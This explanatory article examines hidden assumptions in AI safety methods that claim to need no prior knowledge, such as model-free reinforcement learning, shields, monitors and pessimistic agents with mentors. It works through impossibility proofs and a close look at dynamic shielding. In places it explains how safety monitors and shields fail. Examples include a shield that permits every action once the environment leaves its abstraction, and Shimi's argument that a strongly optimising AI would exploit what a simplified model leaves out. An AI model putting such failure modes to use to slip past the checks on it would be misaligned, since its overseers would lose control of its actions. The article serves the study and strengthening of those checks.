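# Hidden assumptions in AI safety methods that claim to need none

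## What does it mean to say that a safety method needs no prior knowledge?

In machine learning, a safety method is a technique for preventing a system from causing harm, either while it is learning or once people rely on it. Some safety methods restrict what a robot may try. Others monitor a running system and raise an alarm, or look inside a language model for signs that its answer is false. Most need outside information, such as a map of a building or examples that people have marked as dangerous. That information costs money and can be wrong, so researchers try to build methods that need less of it, which they then describe as "model-free", "unsupervised" or free of "prior knowledge".

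Each of these wordings is an assumption-free claim, meaning a claim that a method does without some input. An assumption is a condition on the world, the data or the users that must hold for the method's claim to be true. The term needs a definition because Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, argue that writing on responsible machine learning constantly refers to assumptions but leaves unclear what they are. No method does without assumptions altogether. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody can certify a learning system's behaviour as safe without assuming something about how its surroundings respond. So an assumption-free claim is always about one particular input, and a reader has to look elsewhere for what the method still needs.

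### Agents, environments and data sets

Many of the published cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current *state*, takes an *action*, and gets a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines as a mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

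A *safety rule* is a separate condition that the agent should not break while pursuing a high reward, such as "never drive within half a metre of a person". A *shield* enforces such a rule by blocking or replacing actions when a model predicts that they could violate it. A *monitor* only observes, and raises an alarm when it classifies something as unsafe or abnormal.

Developers of a learned component usually divide their data into several parts. The component learns from the *training set*. Developers use the *tuning set*, which many papers call the validation set, to choose between versions and settings. After training, they use a *calibration set* to fix a threshold, such as the score at which an alarm sounds. They keep the *test set* aside until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new cases. A claim that a method needs no assumptions can be true of one of these sets and false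 of another. For example, a monitor that learns from unlabelled data still depends on labelled accidents if its developers used a tuning set full of them to pick the best of twenty versions.

### What the common claims exclude

"Model-free" is the most precisely defined of the common claims. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines a model as the functions *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. An agent that has both can work out a good policy without acting. Reinforcement learning is mostly about agents that are not given these functions. Such an agent can either learn a model and derive a policy from it ("model-based") or learn a policy without building a model ("model-free").

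That does reduce the prior knowledge needed, but only in one respect. The term "model-free" does not cover where the description of the state comes from, who decides that a state is unsafe, or how many accidents will happen during trial and error. The reward also comes from outside the agent. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, notes that the standard formalism assumes the environment sends it. In a real building, an engineer has to write the code that computes it. A model-free agent may also do all its training in a simulator, which is a model that somebody had to write.

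| Claim | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free | A model of how actions change the environment | Who describes the states and labels the unsafe ones |
| Black-box | Access to a system's internals, such as its weights or source code | How many queries the method needs, and whether the outputs contain the facts that matter |
| Distribution-free | A particular shape for the probability distribution, such as the bell curve | Whether new data come from the same process as the calibration data |
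| Unsupervised | Labels in the training set | Labels in the tuning set, and who selected the "normal" data |
| Zero-shot | Training examples of the task at hand | What the system's earlier, broader training contained |
| No prior knowledge | Whatever the authors count as prior knowledge | Everything else |

Statisticians call a method "distribution-free" if it works whatever the distribution is, provided that the distribution stays the same. This is probably the term that misleads newcomers most, since it sounds as if the method works however the data change.

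"No prior knowledge" has no agreed technical meaning, so it helps to look for the exceptions to the claim. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) explicitly assumes no prior knowledge from the user "except a binary signal" from the environment when a catastrophic failure has occurred. This is far less than the safe starting region or physics model that the paper lists among earlier methods' requirements. But outside a simulator, some sensor or person has to label the failure after the catastrophe to provide that signal.

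The same is true of less common claims, such as "reward-free" exploration. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), the agent explores without any reward and knows nothing about its eventual task. But it receives the cost functions that define what counts as unsafe, and it starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, where τ is the safety limit and κ is a known margin greater than zero.

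### Four assumptions in one warehouse

Four assumptions recur across these methods, and one invented example shows them all. Suppose a robot carries boxes between shelves and must never drive within half a metre of a person. A supplier adds a collision alarm that stops the robot when a scene looks too unusual. The alarm learned what is usual from 1,000 hours of uneventful driving, and the supplier sells it as unsupervised, with no prior knowledge of the warehouse.

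**Abstraction.** The alarm works on a grid of one-metre floor squares, each either free or occupied, rather than on raw sensor readings. This grid is an abstraction, a simplified description of an environment that keeps only the details someone judged to matter for safety. An engineer chose it, and it is too coarse for the rule. A robot and a person in neighbouring squares may be five centimetres apart or nearly two metres apart, but the grid is identical in both cases, so no amount of training data would let the alarm tell them apart.

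**Observability** is the extent to which a method, or the person supervising it, can see the facts that decide whether the next second is safe. The grid comes from a laser scanner that cannot see through shelving, so the alarm receives no information about a worker who is about to step out from behind a rack. Observability is easy to confuse with abstraction, but the two problems need different repairs. A finer grid would help with the half-metre rule but would not reveal the worker behind the rack, which would take another sensor.

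In the general reinforcement learning problem, as Murphy describes it, the world has a hidden state *w*, and the agent receives only an observation *o* = *O*(*w*, *ε*), where *ε* is random noise. In a maze, for example, many locations may share the same view of a door, yet each calls for a different action. Most of the field states its problems as Markov decision processes, the special case where *o* = *w*. A paper that opens with "consider a Markov decision process" has therefore assumed full observation, often without discussing the assumption.

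The alarm's threshold depends on **stationarity**, the condition that the process producing the data does not change between calibration or training and use. In September the supplier sets the threshold so that the alarm stops the robot needlessly about once a week. In December the company hires temporary staff, the aisles fill up, and ordinary scenes now look unusual. The alarm goes off every hour until a supervisor disables it. The robot's own behavior can also break this condition, because workers start to walk in front of it once they learn that it stops for them.

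**Labelled failures.** A labelled failure is an example marked as unsafe, false or abnormal that developers use to train, tune or select a method. The supplier also had recordings of 40 near misses, and shipped the version of the alarm that caught 38 of them. The alarm's training was unsupervised, but the supplier used labelled failures to choose which version to ship, so it is inaccurate to call the product "unsupervised". If all 40 recordings showed people walking upright, catching 38 of them is no evidence that the alarm would detect someone crouching to pick up a box.

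In the warehouse these assumptions fail through bad luck or neglect. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, gives a reason to expect that a very capable AI would make them false through its own competence. The post lists six assumptions that alignment researchers make without noticing. Two of them are close to abstraction and stationarity: that one can study a problem inside a simplified environment, and that averages over present behaviour predict future behaviour. Shimi argues that a system that optimises strongly would exploit whatever the simplification left out and push the world into states that are improbable today. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it.

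### Removed, weakened, moved, or enforced by the benchmark

When a paper announces that its method no longer needs some input, at least four different things may have happened to the assumption.

A safety method described as needing no prior knowledge may in fact need none. Researchers can test this by violating an assumption the method supposedly doesn't need and checking whether it still works as claimed. For example, a robot that needs no floor plan will still find its way after staff rearrange the shelves overnight.

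More often, authors have weakened the requirement for prior knowledge. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) proposes an agent that has limited knowledge of its own dynamics and can perceive what is safe nearby, whereas other approaches require strong assumptions about the whole interaction between agent and environment. The agent still needs prior knowledge, but a designer could plausibly supply this much.

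A method can also move an assumption from one component to another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah (2020) want to free the agent from the priors that usually keep it out of danger. Their agent learns under an automatic instructor that rescues it before it violates a constraint. The instructor needs no knowledge of how to do the task or how the environment works, but it must detect danger in time and have a working way to pull the agent back. The knowledge about danger is therefore in the instructor. This may still be progress, because the instructor needs less than a full model, but anyone assessing the system has to examine the instructor as well as the agent.

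A safety method can move an assumption without hiding it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposed bound on the probability of harm, finds most of the difficulty in one condition, realizability, which requires roughly that the true account of the world be among those the system considers. Checking that condition takes much the same work that the guarantee was supposed to save. The commentary adds that Bengio and colleagues state the condition plainly and list it as future work.

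An assumption is hardest to notice when a benchmark, a standard task on which researchers compare methods, makes it true by construction. David Krueger discusses this case in the post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*. Machine learning researchers routinely assume that data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every data point is a separate draw from one unchanging source. They know this is false for most of the world. The assumption causes no visible problems in research because they split a fixed data set at random into training, tuning and test sets, so it is, in Krueger's phrase, "trivially enforced".

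In the warehouse, this would mean pooling a year of recordings, shuffling them and holding back a fifth for the test. Both the training set and the test set would then contain December scenes, so an alarm that fails on December scenes when it hasn't been trained on any could still get an excellent score. This experiment could not reveal the problem, but training on January to November and testing on December could. Krueger asks for research of this sort, in settings where the usual assumptions could fail.

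Using a simulator introduces other assumptions. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that returning a robot to its starting position is easy in simulation but hard with real hardware, and that a simulator lets a program read the state of the environment directly. Researchers who develop a method only in simulation may therefore unintentionally make it depend on observing the full state and being able to undo every crash.

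Krueger's other term, "leaky abstraction", comes from software engineering, where it means a simplification that fails to hide the details it was supposed to hide. The post's main example is the concept of an agent. Reinforcement learning treats the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange actions and observations. But a real robot's computer is a physical object in the warehouse, and a forklift can run into it.

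Enforcing an assumption can be good engineering. Writing about limits on how capable an AI system will be, Shimi argues that researchers may do without the limit, show that it holds, or make it hold, but that merely assuming it is "not an argument, just a wish". A company that fences off the robot's aisles keeps people out of them, and the fence stays up, whereas a random split protects the method only until the experiment ends.

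### Stated in the abstract, in the body, or nowhere

A hidden assumption is one that the claim depends on but that does not appear in the title, abstract or headline result. Authors may state it in the body of the paper or not state it at all. These two cases are very different, because a careful reader can find and test an assumption stated in the body, and authors who state it there have done most of what honesty requires.

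It still misleads, because many readers never reach page nine. The nearest experimental evidence comes from medicine. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin, meaning wording more favourable than the results justify. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and spin is not quite the same as a missing assumption, but the effect appeared even among specialists.

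Abstracts also tend to make stronger claims than the text behind them. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly some 14,000 articles stated their main result in each section. The discussion section was the most cautious in six of eight journals, though this is one model's judgement of one publisher's journals. Software engineering, a field closer to AI safety, does not look better. Prechelt, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract*, found that only 29% of 362 abstracts covered background, objective, method, result and conclusion, and an abstract could cover all five without mentioning any assumptions. AI agents now read abstracts too. In its main setting, *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests agents that search the literature by title and abstract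 alone, and it warns that abstracts often omit critical details.

The people who rely on safety claims include engineers from other fields, buyers and regulators, who may not know the conventions of reinforcement learning. No researcher in that field would take "model-free" to mean that nobody labelled the unsafe states. An abstract has no room for every condition, but under the checklist of NeurIPS (2022), one of the largest machine learning conferences, authors should state important assumptions in the abstract and introduction. The 2026 version has the same wording.

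Researchers disclose fewer limitations than they should, partly because disclosure looks risky. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers in and around machine learning and saw signs of a stigma around disclosing limitations. Earlier studies reported a similar fear of rejection in management and biomedicine.

Researchers often leave an assumption unstated because they did not notice making it. Even the choice of a single number can involve such an assumption. Most reinforcement learning agents multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. Murphy points out that this amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ at 0.99, a penalty for a collision 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. Researchers can list "γ = 0.99" in a table of settings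 without stating that the agent will almost ignore harm far in the future.

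## Can any method guarantee safety with no assumptions at all?

No method can guarantee safety without assumptions if the guarantee has to cover cases nobody has observed yet. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the standard example of bread: loaves that look a certain way have always been nourishing, so people expect the next one to be too. In 1739 David Hume asked what supports this step from observed to unobserved cases. Logic alone does not, because the next loaf could be poisonous without any contradiction. Experience does not either, because any argument from experience already depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. A safety guarantee for a learning system involves the same step, as when the supplier of the warehouse alarm goes from 1,000 uneventful hours to a claim about hour 1,001.

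### Why data alone cannot choose a rule

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a version of this argument about learning programs. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of *bias* as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A program needs bias in this sense to do more than repeat what it has seen.

Suppose, for example, that the alarm describes each scene by whether it is crowded, whether it is dark and whether the floor is wet. That gives eight kinds of scene, and an engineer has labelled six of them as safe or dangerous. Four rules agree with all six labels, because there are four ways to label the remaining two scenes. Each unseen scene is safe under two of these rules and dangerous under the other two. More recordings of the six familiar scenes will not show which rule is right. To prefer one rule, the program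 needs an assumption that the labels do not provide, such as "similar scenes carry similar risks".

Whichever rule the alarm picks, it gets both unseen scenes right under one of the four possible labellings, one scene right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Its average error is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalised this in one of the "no free lunch" theorems. For any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which A makes fewer errors on unseen cases as targets on which B does. By this count, even cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that makes the fewest errors on held-back data, is no better than choosing the candidate that makes the most. Researchers have proved related results for detecting a language model's false statements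 from true examples alone, and for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

The argument's weak point is that it averages over every possible labelling with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible, because both labels remain equally likely for the next scene, however many scenes the alarm has been trained on. They see no reason to accept that assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already denied that the theorems recommend equal weights. He also argued that knowing the world is not uniformly random does not tell anyone which algorithm suits it, and this point holds even if the objection is correct.

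Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker statement that needs no averaging: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well. This is only a mild warning for everyday prediction, but it rules out an unconditional guarantee, which would have to hold in that situation too.

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), John Norton argues that there are no universal schemes of inductive inference, and that each inference rests on facts that hold in a particular domain. Anyone who has weighed one litre of pure water knows roughly what the next litre weighs, but weighing one box in a warehouse is little help in predicting the weight of the next. The two inferences have the same form, but the first works because of a fact about water. This view suits safety work because people can check the facts an inference rests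 on.

Facts may not settle every dispute about induction, though. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, argues that the central disputes are about the proper standards and aims of induction. For example, no fact about a warehouse determines how much evidence is enough before a robot may drive near people. Norton also argues, in *Induction problem*, that the local view dissolves Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt this, because each local fact seems to need support from an earlier induction.

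### Two warehouses and a closed door

Unlike a prediction algorithm, which can learn from a wrong guess, an agent cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. This allows a short proof of a stronger negative result for agents.

A robot stands at a closed door. At each step it can wait or drive through. In warehouse A, the door leads to the loading bay, which the robot must reach to do its job. In warehouse B, the door leads to an empty lift shaft. Until the robot drives through, its observations and rewards are identical in both warehouses. It may follow any policy, including one that uses random numbers, a perfect memory and unlimited computing time.

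1. At step 1 the robot has the same information in both warehouses, so it drives through with the same probability, *q*₁.
2. If it waits, it again observes the same thing in both. The probability that it first drives through at step 2, *q*₂, is therefore also the same, and so on for every later step.
3. Let *p* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … be the probability that the robot ever drives through. This *p* is the same in A and B.
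4. In B the robot falls down the shaft with probability *p*. In A it fails to do its job with probability 1 − *p*.
5. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

A robot that is 99% safe in B therefore succeeds in A at most 1% of the time. The proof covers all algorithms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), and avoid it by giving their agent a mentor.

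Giving up on the job keeps the robot safe only if waiting is safe. Suppose warehouse A is on fire, the smoke has not yet reached the robot, and the door is the only way out. By the same five steps, the robot's probability of destruction is at least one half in at least one of the warehouses. So no method can guarantee even survival without assumptions.

Every way around the argument relies on outside information. The robot could look through a window in the door or consult a floor plan, or the company could first send in a spare robot it is willing to lose. Knowing the probability of danger would also be enough. If only one such door in a million hides a lift shaft, driving through is a reasonable risk. But a robot at its first door cannot estimate that figure, so somebody has to supply it.

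### Agents that never stop exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extends this reasoning from one door to a lifetime of exploration. A policy's *value* is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current position. This is a weaker demand than it sounds. An agent at the bottom of a lift shaft satisfies it, because no policy could do better from there.

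Cohen and colleagues' theorem puts one condition on the true environment, the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no course of action has a value approaching 1, so the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever. Under that condition, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, such an agent either brings it about or loses the ability to do so. They call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom of action before it could no longer come to harm. A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

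The proof uses the same argument as the door example. Suppose the agent has tried some plan nine times and will never try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has observed, but in it the tenth try leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in that environment too cannot stop after nine tries, or after any other number. So it tries every computable plan infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If a plan carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

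The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and few engineers would promise optimality in every computable environment. An agent that doesn't have to meet that standard can avoid the disaster. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. When it stops exploring depends partly on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigned to the possible environments before it had any data.

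In practice, Cohen and colleagues are challenging *ergodicity*, the assumption that an agent can get from every state to every other state, so that no mistake is permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory relies on it. Researchers also often assume that noise follows a bell curve, and an algorithm built on that assumption may do only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. But an algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a real environment, because it doesn't account for the possibility of catastrophic failure.

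### What a mentor and a prior can buy

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose safety guarantee does not require anyone to define what counts as a disaster. The agent starts with a prior over a set of world-models, mathematical descriptions of how the environment might respond to its actions. At each step it keeps the most probable world-models, taking just enough to cover more than a fraction *β* (say 95%) of the total probability. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. If the worst-case value is zero whatever the agent does, a mentor chooses the action instead. The mentor also takes over if a random draw from the agent's beliefs suggests that the mentor would do considerably better.

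Suppose an event *E* has never happened. The agent's set of world-models contains the true model, *μ*, and a twin, *μ*_*E*, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish the two before *E* happens, just as no observation could distinguish warehouse A from warehouse B. As long as the pessimistic agent keeps the twin in its set, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

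Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes *E* for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, with probability at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c*_*E* · *w*(*μ*)).

Here *w*(*μ*) is the prior probability of the true world-model, and *c*_*E* is the twin's prior probability divided by *w*(*μ*), so the denominator is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be at least 0.99999999. A designer who doesn't know the true world cannot calculate the required *β*. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which could make the true model much more probable by the time the agent takes over. But this doesn't change *c*_*E*, so an event whose twin started out very improbable relative to *μ* still requires extreme pessimism.

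The guarantee is a real achievement, because it covers disasters that nobody has thought of. It also has conditions:

- The true world must be in the agent's set of models, and the mentor's true policy must be in a similar set.
- The set must be rich enough to contain the twin, which limits how hard it can be to compute whether *E* has happened.
- The mentor must not cause the disaster.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. The theorem applies to good events as much as to bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will leave most useful innovations to the mentor. But the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

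### Learning when to do nothing

A competent mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a task policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A point called the origin represents the most familiar input, and inputs farther from it are less familiar. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with making the best choice in every round. The aim is *sublinear* regret, meaning the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows.

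Liaw and Plaut begin with two negative results. One is that if the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This matters because standard algorithms for such problems start by trying every action at least once.

The other result is that if every input lies at distance *T* from the origin, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. A numerical version of the closed-door example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and each commit earns 1 in a good world and loses 999 in a bad one. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining. If *p* is the probability that it ever commits, its expected regret is at least 999*p* in the bad world and at least 1,000(1 − *p*) in the good one. Whatever *p* is, one of these figures is at least 499, or about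 half a point per round.

So their algorithm commits only inside a ball around the origin with radius ln *T*, which is about 7 for 1,000 rounds. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. Outside the ball it always abstains. Liaw and Plaut prove that its expected regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. The algorithm needs no mentor, but it does need the following:

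- Abstaining is always possible and always safe.
- The existing policy does some good at the origin.
- The reward for committing is *Lipschitz*: it changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs.
- The inputs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
- The algorithm knows *L*, the noise level and *T*.

The abstract mentions the option to abstain, the Lipschitz condition and the independent inputs. It does not mention that the algorithm has to know *L* and the noise level, which makes this a hidden assumption, although Liaw and Plaut discuss it openly among their limitations. (A standard trick removes the need to know *T*.)

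The assumption that abstaining is safe probably deserves the most scrutiny. Stopping is usually harmless for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The Lipschitz condition is also hard to meet near people, because a few centimetres can separate a near miss from an injury. The guarantee becomes weak when there are many input features. With ten, the main term of the bound grows slightly faster than *T* to the power 11/12, which is close to linear. Liaw and Plaut also concede that no error in their model is permanent, since any loss averages out over enough further rounds, which is not true of a death.

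### How much the impossibility results rule out

All these proofs are worst-case arguments. Each uses an environment chosen to defeat the algorithm, whereas a real company would normally know which of its doors leads to a lift shaft. The proofs limit what anyone can promise, because an unconditional guarantee must cover the worst case, but they don't predict that a particular robot will fail. They also don't contradict claims about observed cases, such as "no collisions in the 40 warehouses where we tested it".

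Another reply is that real environments have structure, which is why people and machines can learn anything. That is also true, but "the world has structure" is too vague to support a guarantee because, as Wolpert pointed out, it fits too many incompatible algorithms. A guarantee needs a specific claim, such as "nobody in these aisles moves faster than two metres per second". That claim is an assumption, which an engineer can test by timing people.

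The best reply, in my view of the evidence, is that weak assumptions can buy strong guarantees.

 

Sterkenburg and Grünwald build their answer to the no-free-lunch theorems on this point. They argue that many standard algorithms take a model as a second input alongside the data. A model here is a set of candidate rules, and the algorithms' guarantees are relative to that set. For example, *empirical risk minimisation* picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With *n* independent examples and a finite set of |*F*| candidates, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log |*F*| / (2*n*)), whatever distribution the examples come from. For an alarm with 1,000 candidate settings and 10,000 labelled scenes, this bound is less than two percentage points. Picking the candidate with the most errors leads just as reliably to the worst setting, so some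 algorithms are better than others once the model is fixed.

The guarantee still has gaps that matter for safety. The best of the 1,000 settings may be a bad one, someone has to label the 10,000 scenes, and December's scenes do not come from the same distribution as September's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, and add that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning. A neural network has a bias like any other learner, but its developers may be unable to write that bias down or check it.

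These results don't rule out claims that a method can do without one particular input. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs no mentor, and Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no definition of disaster. But a claim that a method needs nothing at all, and is still both safe and successful in unfamiliar surroundings, can be rejected without an experiment. The closed-door example also helps readers find what such a claim leaves out, because they can ask what would make the method act differently in warehouse A and warehouse B. The method either depends on that information or, if there is none, fails in one of the warehouses. For instance, Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent begins with "no prior knowledge", but it relies on a mentor whose advice differs between the two warehouses.

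## What must a shield that learns its own model still be given?

In the closed-door example, somebody has to supply the fact that distinguishes the loading bay from the lift shaft. For a shield, that fact is normally part of a model of the environment, which an engineer writes before the agent acts. Writing the model takes time and skill, and an error in it can let a dangerous action through. Several research groups have therefore built shields that learn the model while the agent trains. In most published experiments, these shields reduce accidents. But the agent has to have some accidents first, and someone still has to define what counts as an accident.

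### A shield built from a given model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Water always flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, and it flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

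Building the shield takes four steps:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a *safety automaton*. This is a small machine that reads each action and water level, and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. It has to keep track of how recently the valve moved, because that decides whether the valve may move again.
2. The engineer writes an abstraction of the tank. With the valve open, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres each second. With the valve closed, it changes by between −1 and 0.
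3. Software combines the two into a *safety game*. One player, the environment, picks any change in level that the abstraction permits. The other player picks the valve setting, and loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. For the tank this game has 602 states.
4. Software works backwards from the error state to find every state in which the environment can force a loss. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of them.

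The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once the agent opens the valve, it must leave it open for three seconds, which lets in at most 6 litres. Opening it at 93 litres therefore brings the level to at most 99, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Once the agent closes the valve, it must leave it closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can drain away. Closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

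The abstraction can be very coarse. It leaves out the heater and gives a range for the inflow instead of an exact value or a probability. With it, the guarantee holds from the start of training, regardless of the agent's learning algorithm or how badly it has learned so far. Computing the shield took less than a second.

The guarantee requires the abstraction to be *conservative*, meaning that it must include everything the real tank can do. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the agent to open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank has overflowed. The construction makes this failure worse. When the level changes in a way that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", which counts as won forever, so the shield permits every action from then on. The reason is that no strategy can be right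 for an environment that breaks the stated conditions. An operator would want an alarm at that moment, but the shield as described doesn't raise one.

The 2017 paper's abstract mentions only the safety rule, not the abstraction. The abstraction appears in the introduction and again in a numbered assumption. In their conclusion, Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for some approximate model of unsafe actions the main downside of their approach, and argue that this need is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment's state.

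These shields also need to observe the facts the rule depends on. In one experiment, the agent plays the submarine video game *Seaquest* from screen images. The shield has to track depth, oxygen and rescued divers, and it reads these directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would need a sensor for each.

### Dynamic shielding: learning the model from past accidents

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) set out to build a shield that doesn't need to be given a model. They claim in the abstract that their method reduces undesired behaviour "without requiring any prior system knowledge". The shield starts with no model, records what the agent does and what happens next, and regularly rebuilds its model during training.

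It uses a variant of an algorithm called RPNI (regular positive and negative inference). The algorithm first gives every sequence of events since the start of an episode its own state. These states form a tree, which reproduces past experience perfectly but predicts nothing new. The algorithm then merges pairs of states, as long as the smaller model still agrees with all the recorded data.

Merging lets the shield guard against accidents that have not happened yet. Suppose the agent held the tank's valve open for five seconds in one episode, closed it, and reopened it a second later, breaking the three-second rule. In another episode, it held the valve open for ten seconds, closed it, and did not reopen it early. If the algorithm merges the two states reached after closing the valve, the shield will block early reopening in both cases, although the agent has made this mistake in only one.

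The original algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merger. Early in training there is little data, so it merges states that are really different, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues' version instead merges two states only if the agent has gone through the same sequence of actions and outcomes from both, and that sequence is longer than a threshold. The threshold is higher while episodes are short, so the algorithm usually merges states more readily as training goes on.

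The learned model also has gaps wherever the agent has not tried an action. Classical shielding permits only what it can prove safe, so it would block these actions and the agent would never learn anything. Waga and colleagues fill each gap with a transition to an extra state that counts as safe, so an untried action is allowed unless merging has linked it to an earlier accident. At the start of training the shield therefore blocks nothing, and it can prevent an accident only after one of the same kind has happened. The goal stated in the introduction is to prevent actions similar to those that have already led to undesired behaviour.

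### What "no prior system knowledge" leaves out

The claim that dynamic shielding needs no system knowledge is true if "system knowledge" means a model of how the environment behaves, as it usually does in this field. But the method still depends on several things that an engineer has to provide or guarantee.

- **A safety rule, and signals that show when it is broken.** Waga and colleagues introduce the rule among their preliminaries, as an input to every shield.
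- **A small, finite set of observations for the shield.** In a simulated driving task, the shield receives the car's position on a grid of 60-pixel squares, its heading as one of eight directions, and whether it has just hit a wall. In a car-racing game the agent learns from images, but the shield receives only whether the car is on the road, on grass or out of the arena, and which way the road curves. A program written for the purpose computes these facts from the colours of certain pixels. The paper mentions the simplification in its experiments section and gives the details in an appendix.
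- **Determinism.** Once the agent and the environment have both made their moves, the outcome must always be the same. The paper states this in its description of the algorithm and again in its last paragraph.

Determinism still allows the environment's moves to be random. The tank's inflow varies at random, for example, but the shield observes it and treats it as a move. In a taxi task where a collision sometimes breaks the taxi, the breakdown also counts as a move. The method can't handle randomness that the shield doesn't observe. If the valve sometimes sticks and no sensor reports it, the same recorded sequence will end in an overflow on one day and not on another, and no deterministic model can fit both records.

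The experiments could not reveal this problem, because Waga and colleagues changed the benchmarks to fit the method. They removed all randomness except what the shield could observe as a move, and replaced continuous actions with a short list of choices. In the racing game, they also fixed the course and smoothed its curves. They report these changes openly, but the changed benchmarks make an assumption true by construction, as do the random splits that Krueger criticises.

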